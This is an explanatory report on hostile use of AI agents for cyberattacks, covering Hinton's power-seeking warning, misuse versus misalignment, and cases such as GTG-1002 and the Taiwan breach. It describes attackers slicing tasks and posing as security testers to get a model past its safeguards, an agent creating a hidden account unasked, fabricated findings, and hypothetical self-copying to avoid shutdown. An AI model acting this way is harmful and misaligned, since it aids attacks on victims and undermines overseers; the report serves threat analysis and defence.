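# Malicious use of advanced AI by states and non-state groups: autonomous agents, threat models and safeguards

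## Background: AI agents, their operators and Hinton's warning

Malicious use of AI is the deliberate use of AI systems to cause harm. Older systems produced a text, an image or a prediction, and a person who wanted to cause harm had to plan what to do with it. AI agents can take a goal and work out the steps themselves. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on the neural networks behind today's AI, described a possible consequence in May 2023, just after he resigned from Google. According to the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he asked his audience to imagine that a bad actor such as the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, gave robots the ability to create their own sub-goals. He said one of these might eventually be "I need to get more power".

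Hinton called this a worst case and "kind of a nightmare scenario". He also told the BBC that he expected AI to bring many more benefits than risks in the shorter term, and that he did not think development should stop. His remark was a thought experiment and does not by itself explain why a robot would want power.

Hinton explained his reasoning in an interview with PBS, where he compared a sub-goal to the taxi a traveller needs to reach the airport. Getting more control is a sub-goal that helps with nearly every task people might assign, so he expects a system that can form sub-goals to arrive at that one quickly. Researchers call the general thesis instrumental convergence. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that, at a technology conference that same month, Hinton worried that "sooner or later" someone would build in the ability to create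 sub-goals, and noted that some versions of the technology, such as ChatGPT, already had it.

Hinton told MIT Technology Review, in an interview quoted by Business Insider, that leaders would hand over such choices because anyone who wants robots to be good at killing will not want to "micromanage them". He also said on the podcast One Decision that the builder of a battle robot would want to give it goals such as not getting wiped out. In that case self-preservation comes from the operator's orders, so there is no need to assume that the machine develops it unprompted.

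The Putin scenario combines two dangers that can also occur separately. An obedient robot army threatens its targets even if it never forms an aim of its own. A machine can also form harmful sub-goals while working for someone who means well, as Hinton argued in September 2026. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, recounts his example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people. A really smart one, Hinton said, would understand that whoever set the task wanted a better world for people to live in. This is reassuring only if the operator means well. If the operator wants people dead, the smarter system is more dangerous because it reads that intention correctly.

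### What an AI agent is

Every agent is built around a model, a program that has learned patterns from large amounts of data. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. In a chatbot, the model responds to the user's message and then does nothing until the user writes again.

An agent runs the same kind of model in a loop. The model receives a goal and a record of what has happened so far, then selects an action, such as opening a web page or running a piece of code. Software carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model. The cycle repeats until the agent reaches the goal, gives up or meets a limit. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, uses the word scaffolding for the tools around the model (memory, a web browser, a computer interface) and the code that connects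 them. Scaffolding can also divide a job among several agents. It is ordinary software, and people outside the company that trained the model can write it.

A fraudster can use a chatbot to write a convincing letter, but must still find the victims, send the letters, answer the replies and collect the money. With an agent, the fraudster can try to hand over every step.

The fraudster in this example is the operator, meaning the person, group or government that gives an agent its goal and directs it. The outcome the operator asks for is the final goal, and the intermediate aims the agent sets itself along the way are sub-goals. The degree of autonomy is the share of an operation's decisions that the agent makes without human approval. An operator can keep that share low by putting a human in the loop, which means that a person must approve an action before the agent takes it.

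*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a harmless example. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small office vending machine. Anthropic was the operator and profit was the final goal. Claude had to work out what employees wanted, find suppliers and set prices. It sourced speciality drinks competently, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and ended the month at a loss. A later version, with a second agent as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. These trials are a poor guide to what agents can do now, but a hostile operator would use the same arrangement, in which a human gives a short instruction and the agent then makes a long series of choices on its own.

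Who can become an operator depends on how a developer releases its model. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and customers send requests over the internet, so the developer can monitor use, block requests and close accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own hardware, and the developer cannot monitor that use or recall the copies. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which few organisations can afford. Users who download a model avoid that expense, though running a large one still takes powerful hardware.

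### Who counts as a malicious actor

Hinton's example was a head of state, and a report in Fortune (2023) extended the concern to malicious individuals, groups and nation-states. All of them intend harm, and Bengio and colleagues define malicious use by intent alone, as using something to cause harm on purpose. Intent is not enough to make an actor a threat, so in this report a malicious actor is one that intends harm, has some capability to cause it and has access to a suitable model. Capability covers the skills, money, staff and equipment the actor has without AI. Access covers which models the actor can use and who sets the terms of use.

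The three vary independently. A lone individual may want to kill people but have only a laptop, and an intelligence service with every skill it needs may be under orders not to act. AI mainly changes capability. This change is called uplift, meaning the harm an actor can do with AI beyond what the same actor could do without it.

| Actor | Usual aim | Capability without AI | Likely access to models |
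|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Military advantage, espionage, control of their own population | Large budgets, trained staff, legal power over companies at home | Models of their own, plus commercial, open-weight or stolen ones |
| State-linked groups | A government's aims, sometimes mixed with private profit | Often professional, sometimes with state protection | Commercial and open-weight models, perhaps also a sponsor's |
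| Criminal groups | Money | Uneven, but they can buy tools and services from one another | Commercial accounts, often under false names, and open-weight models |
| Politically motivated hackers | Publicity or disruption for a cause | Usually modest | Commercial and open-weight models |
| Terrorist groups | Death and fear in the service of a cause | Committed members, few specialists | Commercial and open-weight models |
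| Lone individuals | Grievance, ideology, gain, sometimes curiosity | Whatever one person knows and can buy | Commercial and open-weight models |

The categories in the table overlap in practice. A government may hire criminals, tolerate them in return for favours, or disguise its own officers as activists. A state-linked group is therefore any group that works for a government or in its interest, whether or not the government admits it.

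Calling someone a bad actor is also a judgement, and people dispute it. Business Insider quotes Hinton giving "Putin or DeSantis" as examples of bad actors who would use AI to win wars or manipulate electorates. Ron DeSantis is the elected governor of Florida, and many of his voters would reject the comparison. Governments disagree in much the same way, and what one considers intelligence gathering another may consider an attack.

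In this report, "hostile" describes a government in relation to those it attacks or represses, including its own citizens. "Malicious" describes a use of AI in which the operator intends harm that criminal law, human rights law or the laws of war forbid. Both words can apply to democracies as well as dictatorships, and they refer mainly to particular operations rather than whole countries. Some cases are still hard to classify, especially in war, where each side tends to claim that it is defending itself.

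### Misuse, accident and misalignment

Suppose a criminal group tells an agent to lock one company's files and demand a ransom. If the agent does so, that is misuse. If it confuses two networks and locks a hospital's files as well, that is an accident in the course of misuse. If it copies itself to an outside server, unasked, so that nobody can switch it off before it finishes, it is misaligned, because it is pursuing an aim that its operator did not give it.

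The criminals are to blame in all these cases, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) separates them because the remedies differ. The paper sets out the approach of the AI company Google DeepMind. It defines the adversary in misuse as the user, so a developer should restrict access and watch for abuse. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI system, and the developer has to train it better and contain it in case the training fails. Mistakes involve no adversary. The paper's example is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it did not know that the line needed maintenance. Ordinary testing does much to prevent such errors. The paper also includes structural risks, which are harms that arise from the interaction of many parties when no single one is at fault.

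The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from a mistake by whether the system knew that it was causing harm its developer did not intend, and they concede that they stretch the word "know" far enough to cover even something like an instinctive bias. They also expect some cases to combine categories, such as a misaligned model that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its own weights. Hinton's scenario is also a combination, but it starts with the malicious person.

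A larger problem is their definition of misuse as harm "against the intent of the developer". This suits a company with customers, but it excludes sabotage by a defence ministry that trains its own model for the purpose, because the developer and the user want the same thing. In this report, misuse therefore means harm that the operator intends, regardless of who built the model.

Defining misalignment also requires deciding whose intentions to measure it against. Bengio and colleagues note that these could be the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. When the subject is hostile operators, the operator's intentions are the useful standard. An agent that faithfully helps to carry out a massacre then counts as aligned. That sounds perverse, but it separates two easily confused questions, whether the agent does what its operator wants and whether anyone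 should want it. A commercial model that refuses a terrorist's request is a separate case, because its maker's safeguard has worked and the model has not adopted an aim of its own.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI agents with general, roughly human-like ability, could cause catastrophe if misaligned. They also argue that aligned agents would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to a malicious operator. They think some approaches to alignment could, in principle, avoid increasing the risk of misuse, but that good governance would still be essential.

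### The argument for concern

Hinton's remark compresses a longer argument, which has five premises.

1. Hostile actors will have capable agents, whether they build, buy, steal or download them.
2. They will let these agents choose the intermediate steps. Owning an agent does not commit anyone to trusting it, so this does not follow from the first premise.
3. Delegation of this kind lets them do more harm than before. The comparison is with the same actor without AI, in a world where the defenders have AI as well.
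4. Some agents will adopt sub-goals that their operators did not want.
5. Present safeguards do not bind the most dangerous actors. Hinton told the *New York Times* that it was "hard to see" how to stop bad actors from using AI for bad things, as Taylor (2023), in *'The Godfather of A.I.' warns of 'nightmare scenario'*, reports.

The argument depends more on some premises than on others. Without premise 4, there is still reason to worry about misuse, because agents that always follow orders can do great harm for a bad operator. Premise 4 adds the possibility that the operator loses control. It is the only one of the five that gives a hostile government a selfish reason to be careful, since a ruler who believes it should hesitate to grant agents the freedom that premise 2 describes. If premise 3 is false, however, little of the argument remains, because hostile actors would have new tools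 but would do about as much damage as they do now.

The full scenario Hinton described also requires all five premises to hold for the same operator. A lone attacker may be willing to leave every step to an agent but depend on a commercial model whose maker can close the account. A government that runs its own model avoids that dependence, but its generals may insist on approving each strike.

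## How agents set sub-goals, and how much their operators still decide

Software agents are ordinarily designed to create their own sub-goals, because they need to break a task into parts even for simple jobs such as planning a holiday. Hinton imagined Putin giving robots this ability, which makes it sound like an optional extra that only a reckless leader would add. Operators still choose how many of the resulting decisions to leave to the agent, and that choice varied across four hacking operations that came to light between late 2025 and November 2026.

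### From a final goal to a list of tasks

The traveller in Hinton's interview wants to be on another continent. To get there, the traveller must first reach an airport. This sub-goal has parts of its own, such as finding out when the flight leaves and ordering a taxi. If no taxi comes, the traveller keeps the original goal and turns to the train, which had been the second choice.

A system of several agents handles a job in much the same way. One agent, the planner, receives the final goal as text and writes a list of smaller tasks. It gives each task to a worker, another agent running in its own loop with its own tools. The worker tries the task and writes the outcome in a record shared by all the agents. The planner then reads the record, drops failed tasks, adds tasks that the results have made possible, reorders the list and hands out work again. The planner and workers can be copies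 of the same model with different instructions.

A sub-goal in such a system is a line of text that one agent writes and another receives as its assignment. The second agent may not know what the assignment is for. For example, it may be told only to check whether a password works. Attackers have exploited this lack of context to get round the safeguards of commercial models.

ARTEX, an open-source program that several hacking groups used in 2026, is a harness (another word for scaffolding), according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. It gives whatever model the operator connects to it a set of tools, a shared record of discoveries and a planner that divides an intrusion into tasks for several agents. The agents in CAIRN, a similar program, observe, assess, decide and act, according to Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack,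 warns of growing threats*. Every agent runs this same loop, whether its task is harmless or malicious.

The planner also has to decide which routes deserve more effort. The Israeli security company Dream found an unusually full record of how one system did this in an archive of 1,395 files, which the system had produced during a July 2026 operation against Taiwanese government systems. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты самостоятельно провели 12 волн атак на госсистемы Тайваня, взломав 85 аккаунтов*, a Russian-language account of Dream's findings, the system gave every possible weakness a starting probability of 50 percent and revised it as evidence came in. Above 95 percent, it treated the weakness as confirmed and built it into its plans. Above 70 percent, it assigned more effort, and below 30 percent, it abandoned the lead.

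These thresholds made it much easier to drop a lead than to confirm one. In Bayesian reasoning, the method Dream identified, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds. To confirm a weakness, the system had to move from 50 percent (odds of 1 to 1) to 95 percent (19 to 1), which required evidence 19 times more likely to appear if the weakness was real than if it was not. To drop one, it had to move from 50 percent to 30 percent (3 to 7), which required evidence only about 2.3 times more likely to appear if the weakness was not real than if it was. This suits an attacker who has many leads and doesn't need any particular one to succeed.

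The system also scored whole sequences of steps. It combined the share of steps it had already confirmed with an estimate of the risk that some obstacle would block the rest, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026). It gave its best sequence, which used staff accounts to reach internal systems, a 99 percent chance of success. The sequence then worked for 84 of 85 accounts, or 98.8 percent, and SecureWorld treats the match as validation. The match is weak evidence of good forecasting because the system estimated the chance that the route would work at all, not the share of accounts for which it would work. The system had also tested part of the route before it made the estimate, according to The Insider.

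When the system ran out of known ways to break in, it searched for new ones. Dream counted five "Learning Cycles", the name in the system's files for rounds in which agents searched public databases and security publications for methods that fitted the target, ranked what they found and passed it on to the next wave of attacks. "Learning" here means looking things up, as a human hacker would. Much of this research was unproductive. For example, the agents found published sample code for the government's login system, studied it and listed several possible flaws, but none produced a confirmed break-in.

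The Taiwan system ran on two free agent programs, Hermes and OpenClaw. Neither was built for offence, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* describes OpenClaw as a personal assistant that people run on their own computers. Anyone who downloads it gets an agent that can set sub-goals.

A smaller case suggests that an operator may need to give an agent very little instruction. In July 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking hacker who ran an agent on the Chinese model DeepSeek. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* recounts that after the hacker sent one instruction through the messaging app Telegram, the agent compared possible targets by how serious their flaws were and how many people used the product, then picked a new one itself. It also started attacks without further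 orders. But the damage that Unit 42 could confirm came from the hacker's manual work, so an agent that can choose its own sub-goals may not achieve them.

### Five decisions

Measuring an operation's degree of autonomy by counting every decision would be hopeless, because an agent makes thousands of choices and most are trivial. It is more useful to ask who makes each of five decisions that every attack involves:

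- **Target:** whom or what to attack.
- **Route:** which way in to try, and in what order.
- **Execution:** which individual actions to take along the route, and when.
- **Escalation:** whether to go on to a stage that does more harm or carries more risk, such as from examining a system to breaking into it.
- **Use:** what to take, and what to do with it afterwards.

A person can make each of these decisions case by case, leave it to the agent, or settle it beforehand with a rule. For example, an operator who sets up a system to launch every attack that looks workable has made the escalation decision once for all future cases, even though no human is involved when an attack starts.

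### GTG-1002: human approval between stages

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against roughly 30 organisations and found that the attackers were running it through Claude, Anthropic's own model. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002.

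The operators chose the targets. Claude then planned each attack and divided it into tasks for other instances of itself. These instances mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and prepared a way in. The work then paused until a person had read the findings and agreed to continue. People also authorised the use of stolen login details to move deeper into a network, and made the final decision about which data to take. Between these approvals the agents needed little guidance. They kept their own notes, so a campaign could resume on another day without anyone having to reconstruct its progress.

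Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and puts the human part at 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. It bases this on the tempo, volume and pattern of activity and does not give the calculation. It does give times for two sequences of work, which allow a rough check. In one of them, which ran from the first scan to a foothold inside the target, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human reviewer for two to ten minutes. The human share is the reviewer's time divided by the total time:

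- Shortest review, longest AI work: 2 ÷ (2 + 240) = 0.8 percent.
- Longest review, shortest AI work: 10 ÷ (10 + 60) = 14 percent.

The human share of the time was therefore between roughly 1 and 14 percent. The low end assumes the shortest review went with the longest job, and the high end assumes the reverse. If short reviews went with short jobs and long reviews with long ones, the share was only 3 to 4 percent. The other sequence, a theft from a database, took Claude two to six hours and the reviewer five to 20 minutes, so the range was again about 1 to 14 percent. Anthropic's estimate of 10 to 20 percent is higher, perhaps because these times leave out choosing the targets and persuading Claude that the work was a legitimate security test.

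The time operators spend is a poor measure of their control. A general who approves a strike in one minute has still decided on it. GTG-1002's operators spent very little time on each target, but they still made three of the five decisions: target, escalation and use.

The operators' control still had gaps. In Anthropic's timeline of the database theft, Claude creates a hidden account for later access and downloads the results before any human reviews them. Human reviewers then decide which data the attackers will finally take. The hidden account served the operators' purpose, but it is also a modest, real example of the sub-goal that worries Hinton, gaining more control, since more control over a network helps with almost anything an attacker might want to do there next.

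### The Taiwan operation: agents that changed course by themselves

The system whose files Dream found carried out 12 waves of attacks over about four days in early July 2026, using up to eight agents at a time. It started from one government website and mapped 21 connected government systems. It took control of 85 staff accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream did not name the targeted country. The *Financial Times* identified it as Taiwan, and Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs then confirmed an attack on government agencies.

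The agents chose the route and carried out the steps. In *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, Lagonsin (2026) reports that they changed tactics when something blocked them and checked their own findings without human direction at each step. No account of Dream's findings describes approvals like those GTG-1002's operators gave between stages.

It is less clear who chose the targets. Diana Kelley of the security company Noma Security told SecureWorld that humans appear to have selected the initial targets and objectives. The operation later spread to government suppliers, a government email system, Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. If the agents chose those later targets, they took over part of the targeting as well. CyberScoop quotes Dream as saying "the attacker didn't stop at primary targets", but "the attacker" could mean the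 software or the person behind it.

Accounts also differ on how far this expansion got. Lagonsin writes that the operation moved into the additional organisations, while SecureWorld says the system scanned them for weaknesses. Inc. Russia notes that Dream gives no evidence of a successful break-in at the nuclear agency or the energy companies, so it is safer to conclude only that the agents looked for a way in.

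People had also done a good deal before the attack began. *ИИ впервые почти автономно взломал государственные системы*, a 2026 article on the Russian technology site iXBT, cites Dream for the point that such an operation needs someone to configure the system for its task, tune how the agents work together and adjust their decision logic. The thresholds of 95, 70 and 30 percent may be an example of a decision that a person made in advance by setting a rule, though the accounts of Dream's report do not establish who set them.

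### Vapor Panda: one controller, 200 organisations

Vapor Panda, a Chinese-linked espionage group named by the American security company CrowdStrike, began using ARTEX on 17 October 2026, at about the same time as other groups. Over the next 11 days, a single ARTEX controller directed attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*. The targets included foreign ministries, American defence and semiconductor companies, and telecommunications providers.

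CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers acted inside the networks of at least nine organisations. The company also told CyberScoop that about 140 of the targets were compromised, The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* reports. That figure is an estimate because it includes cases in which CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the intrusion succeeded.

A human picked the targets and set the goals, and the model chose the commands. In transcripts recovered by CrowdStrike, entries labelled "human instruction" show an operator stepping in, in Chinese, to tell the agents what to look for. One instruction was to find computers without CrowdStrike's monitoring software. The operator also supplied material from old leaks that the agents used to get into a Greek government body. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike as saying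 that elsewhere the agents pursued several routes at once and switched when one failed.

This operator was more involved than the phrase "AI-run attack" suggests and could steer the campaign, but could not have supervised it in detail. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that a person at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, and that with ARTEX the rate could exceed 1,500. At that rate a new command goes out every 2.4 seconds, too fast for anyone to read and approve each one. Even working ten hours a day for all 11 days, one person would have had only about 33 minutes for each of 200 organisations.

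### exploit_agent: no approval before the attack

On 16 November 2026 Google's threat researchers reported on a system called exploit_agent, which they had found on a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet. It consists of several agents with access to both commercial and locally run models. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* reports that when the maker of a popular web application publishes a security update, the agents work out which flaw it repairs, write an attack on that flaw and launch it against organisations that have not yet installed the update. The system therefore does not need to discover previously unknown flaws.

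GTG-1002's agents had to wait for approval before they moved from finding a weakness to attacking it. The operator of exploit_agent set it up to make that move automatically. This is the clearest documented case of a human giving up the decision to escalate, at least for the first break-in.

Much else about the system is unknown. The server held data stolen from victims, but NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not establish that the data came from the system's own attacks. Google also did not say how many victims there were or name the operator. A configuration note, partly in Russian, calls the system a pilot, so it may have been a trial. The server also held scripts for the later stages of an intrusion, but their presence does not show whether a person or an agent ran them.

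Google inferred from data about the victims that the operator was interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education. If so, a person probably chose the general field. It is unclear whether a person or the software picked the individual sites.

### Who decided what

| Decision | GTG-1002 (September 2025) | Taiwan (July 2026) | Vapor Panda (October 2026) | exploit_agent (reported November 2026) |
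|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | People | Probably people at first, later perhaps agents | People | Probably a person for the general field, unclear for individual sites |
| Route | Agents | Agents | Agents, with help from the operator | Agents |
| Execution | Agents | Agents, plus an unknown amount of manual work | Agents | Agents |
| Escalation | People, between stages | Apparently agents, though experts dispute this | Operator steps in at decision points | Agents for the first break-in, unclear afterwards |
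| Use | Agents sort the data, people make the final choice | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The second premise of the argument for concern was that hostile operators would let agents choose the intermediate steps. All four operators did so for route and execution. The evidence is weaker for escalation, and there is no clear case of an operator leaving the choice of target entirely to an agent. The last row has the most gaps, which matters because the harm from a stolen personnel file depends on who reads it and why.

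The table does not show a steady increase in autonomy either. Vapor Panda's operator was more involved in October 2026 than the Taiwan attackers appear to have been in July, despite three more months of AI progress. A spy agency has reasons to stay involved. Google's researchers found that attack programs of this kind "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. The agent in Unit 42's case mistakenly made its operator's files visible to anyone on the internet.

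Outsiders also learned about the Taiwan operation and exploit_agent from exposed files. The public record therefore overrepresents careless operators, and outsiders don't know how much freedom careful ones give their agents. Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd told SecureWorld that the Taiwan operation was not the first government attack driven by AI but "the first one we've heard about". That is plausible but inherently hard to check.

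### Fabricated results

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, which gave GTG-1002's operators a practical reason to keep people involved. It reported login details that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check everything it claimed, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

By July 2026 the Taiwan attackers had handed much of this checking to the software. Separate agents retested each finding before the system accepted it, and Dream counted seven false alarms that the system caught and discarded without needing a person. In one, an agent had mistaken a slow server response for a security flaw, and repeated tests traced the delay to an email fault. The count comes from the system's own files, so it excludes any errors the system missed.

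The models still produce many false results. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, fixed two flaws. Hundreds of supposed exploits for those flaws then appeared online and did not work. Google's report describes a flood of such AI-written attacks, according to Help Net Security. Defenders had to test each one, and the false exploits waste attackers' time too.

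This limit matters less when an agent can quickly test its claims. It can try a password on an account and discard it within seconds if it fails. No such test can establish whether a stolen document is valuable or merely looks secret. Claude made that kind of mistake when it presented public information as a discovery. Automated checking should therefore weaken the case for human review of routes and execution sooner than the case for human review of what to do with the results.

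### The dispute over "fully autonomous"

Journalists and experts have called several of these operations fully autonomous or fully automated, often using stronger terms than the investigators did. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) reported that Anthropic had uncovered what it said was the first documented case of a fully automated cyberattack. Anthropic's own report describes an attack "largely executed without human intervention at scale" and lists the points where people had to give approval.

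There has been sharper disagreement about how autonomous the attack on Taiwan was. Kenny Huang, who chairs the Taiwan Network Information Center, called it the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government, according to Egypt Independent's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). Dream called it "near-autonomous", although it also wrote that the system could "adapt mid-operation without human intervention". Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs said the hackers combined manual operations with attacks by AI agents, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

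In Inc. Russia, two Russian security experts questioned the label by different standards. Alexander Gostev of Kaspersky accepted that the evidence shows a high level of automation but said it does not prove that people were absent from every stage. He said someone had probably chosen the target, prepared the equipment and written the task. Denis Kuvshinov of Positive Technologies thought the important question was whether a person made decisions after the launch, such as which weakness to use or which server to move to next.

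Gostev's objection is correct, but no malicious use could meet the standard it sets, because an operator who wants harm has by definition supplied the goal. An attack with no human at any stage would be a different subject, with the AI system itself as the adversary. Kuvshinov's test is more useful. It leaves the choice of the initial target to the operator and covers the decisions an operator can hand over, which are route, execution, escalation and use.

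By that test, the Taiwan case remains unresolved. Dream's files are good evidence of what the agents did, but they do not rule out that a person also worked outside the system, and the ministry's account suggests that someone did. Both findings may be correct. The files cover about four days in early July, and the ministry did not specify in detail the period of the attacks it investigated, so the manual work could have come before or after the agents' part.

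Google's position changed within a few months. Google Threat Intelligence Group's September 2026 report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, describes a criminal who used agents to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of login details in under six hours. The agents fixed problems without manual help. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* nevertheless quotes Google as saying it had not yet seen attackers use "fully autonomous pipelines against targets in the wild". Google wrote this a month after Dream's disclosure, so it either did not count the Taiwan operation as fully autonomous or was describing only what its own researchers had observed.

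In early November, Rohit Nambiar, one of those researchers, told iTnews that there was no evidence of hacking without a human in the loop. The report of 16 November then said that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" and that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time".

Google's statements in September and November can both be true. In September it wrote only that it had not yet observed a complete attack without people, and in November it reported that two stages of an attack had run without them. Google appears to regard a complete attack of this kind as still to come, since OKDiario's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* reports that the November document forecasts attacks with almost no human involvement within one to three months.

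## What AI agents add for governments, criminals and individuals

An attack that runs with almost no human involvement is not necessarily more harmful than one a person directs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, treats autonomy and harm as separate questions. A human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it describes. The third premise of the argument for concern is about harm, so testing it means estimating uplift, the harm that AI adds to what an actor could do without it.

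### Why uplift is hard to measure

Nobody can observe uplift directly, because each attack happens once, either with AI or without it. If a gang steals a million records with an agent's help, investigators can work out the uplift only by estimating how many it would have stolen by hand, with older hacking software or by hiring someone.

A South Korean case shows how rough the estimates are. Seoul police arrested seven suspects who had allegedly broken into about 90 organisations between September 2025 and October 2026 and taken 8.2 million records. The alleged ringleader began using generative AI heavily in August, after which the operation grew considerably, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations*. Cybernews' *South Korea hackers net $226 from extortion attempt* reports that police suspect the group used AI tools in 60 of the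 90 break-ins. If all 60 happened after the start of August, the group's break-ins rose from fewer than three a month to about 24, a ninefold increase.

That sum may well be wrong, since Cybernews also dates the group's use of AI to at least September 2025. Even if the dates are right, the ringleader had almost a year more practice by August and may have moved on to easier targets. But police were already arresting accomplices in July, so the gang grew more productive while it was losing people, though some of those arrested had only made threatening phone calls.

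The answer also depends on whether one counts break-ins or money. AI may have helped the gang break into many more places, but the gang made almost no money. It demanded about $272,000 from 38 organisations, and the only one that paid sent $226.

Anthropic describes uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth. Speed is how quickly an attack moves from one stage to the next, and scale is how many victims an actor can handle at once. Depth is how far the actor gets into a victim's systems and into work that used to need a specialist. An actor can gain a lot in one and nothing in the others. The Korean gang, for example, seems to have gained mostly in scale. All three describe the attack rather than the damage to the victims.

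### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, tried to assess many actors by a common standard. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for malicious cyber activity. Anthropic banned more accounts than this, but the researchers kept only those with enough detail to match the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, so the sample is not random. They recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

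Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. Conventional risk formulas multiply their factors, so a zero in any of them makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues wanted cases such as working malware that nobody has used yet to stay visible. If such a case rates 0.9 out of 1 for threat profile, 0.9 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact, multiplying gives 0. Adding with equal weights, assumed here for illustration, gives 1.8 out of 3, or 60 on the 100-point scale.

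The score therefore ranks accounts by how much attention they deserve from defenders. It does not predict whether an attack will succeed, and it does not measure uplift, although the second component comes close. A skilled spy with a dangerous target could score highly even if Claude helped with little that the spy could not have done alone.

The share of actors who scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months of the study to 56.1 percent in the second six months. Requests connected with listing the accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9 percent and those connected with automated data theft by 6.2 percent, while those connected with developing attack tools fell by 12 percent. The number of techniques used by the median actor stayed at 16.

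Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. Investigators who have learned what to look for will find more of what an account did, and a fuller record can produce a higher score. Claude also became more capable during the year. A rise caused by that would be real uplift, but it would reflect changes in the model more than in the people using it.

To avoid comparing skill partly with itself, the researchers removed technical sophistication from the score and then measured how closely it tracked the remaining components. The correlation was r = 0.28, so differences in skill account for roughly 8 percent (r²) of the variation in the rest of the score.

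The sample can't show that skill hardly matters any more, because it leaves out skilled attackers who avoided detection and unskilled ones who did too little for anyone to map. Leaving out both ends of a range usually weakens a correlation. The score also reflects how worrying an actor's use of Claude was, including harm that had not happened yet. Unskilled people may get dangerous help nearly as often as experts but still fail more often when they try to use it.

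Only 54 of the accounts (6.5 percent) used Claude for lateral movement, which means going from one compromised computer to others in the same network, while 560 (67 percent) used it to develop malware. Up to March 2026, then, most of these actors were using AI to prepare attacks rather than to move around inside a victim's network. The 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample. GTG-1002, the Chinese group that ran its spying campaign through Claude, scored the full 100. It used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk actors, but differed in how its agents chained them together.

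Anthropic also sees only what happens on its own platform. It can read a request for malware but often can't tell whether anyone used the result, and it can't see what the same person did by hand or with another company's model. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) describes an operator who ran into the safeguards of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and switched to more permissive Chinese models. Anthropic's data doesn't cover what people do after such a switch. Outside Anthropic, researchers at Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, found that malicious uses of AI varied widely in sophistication, depending on the actors' own knowledge, which suggests that skill still matters.

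### The spread of ARTEX

ARTEX, the agent program that Vapor Panda used in October, appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. Its developer, who goes by "Autumn-27", said it was for authorised security testing. The FBI says attackers were using it by August. The developer took the original down on 8 October after reports of abuse, but by then other people were modifying copies and a commercial version was circulating. India's computer emergency team warned on 4 November about a group using ARTEX and two similar programs against financial and cryptocurrency businesses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026).

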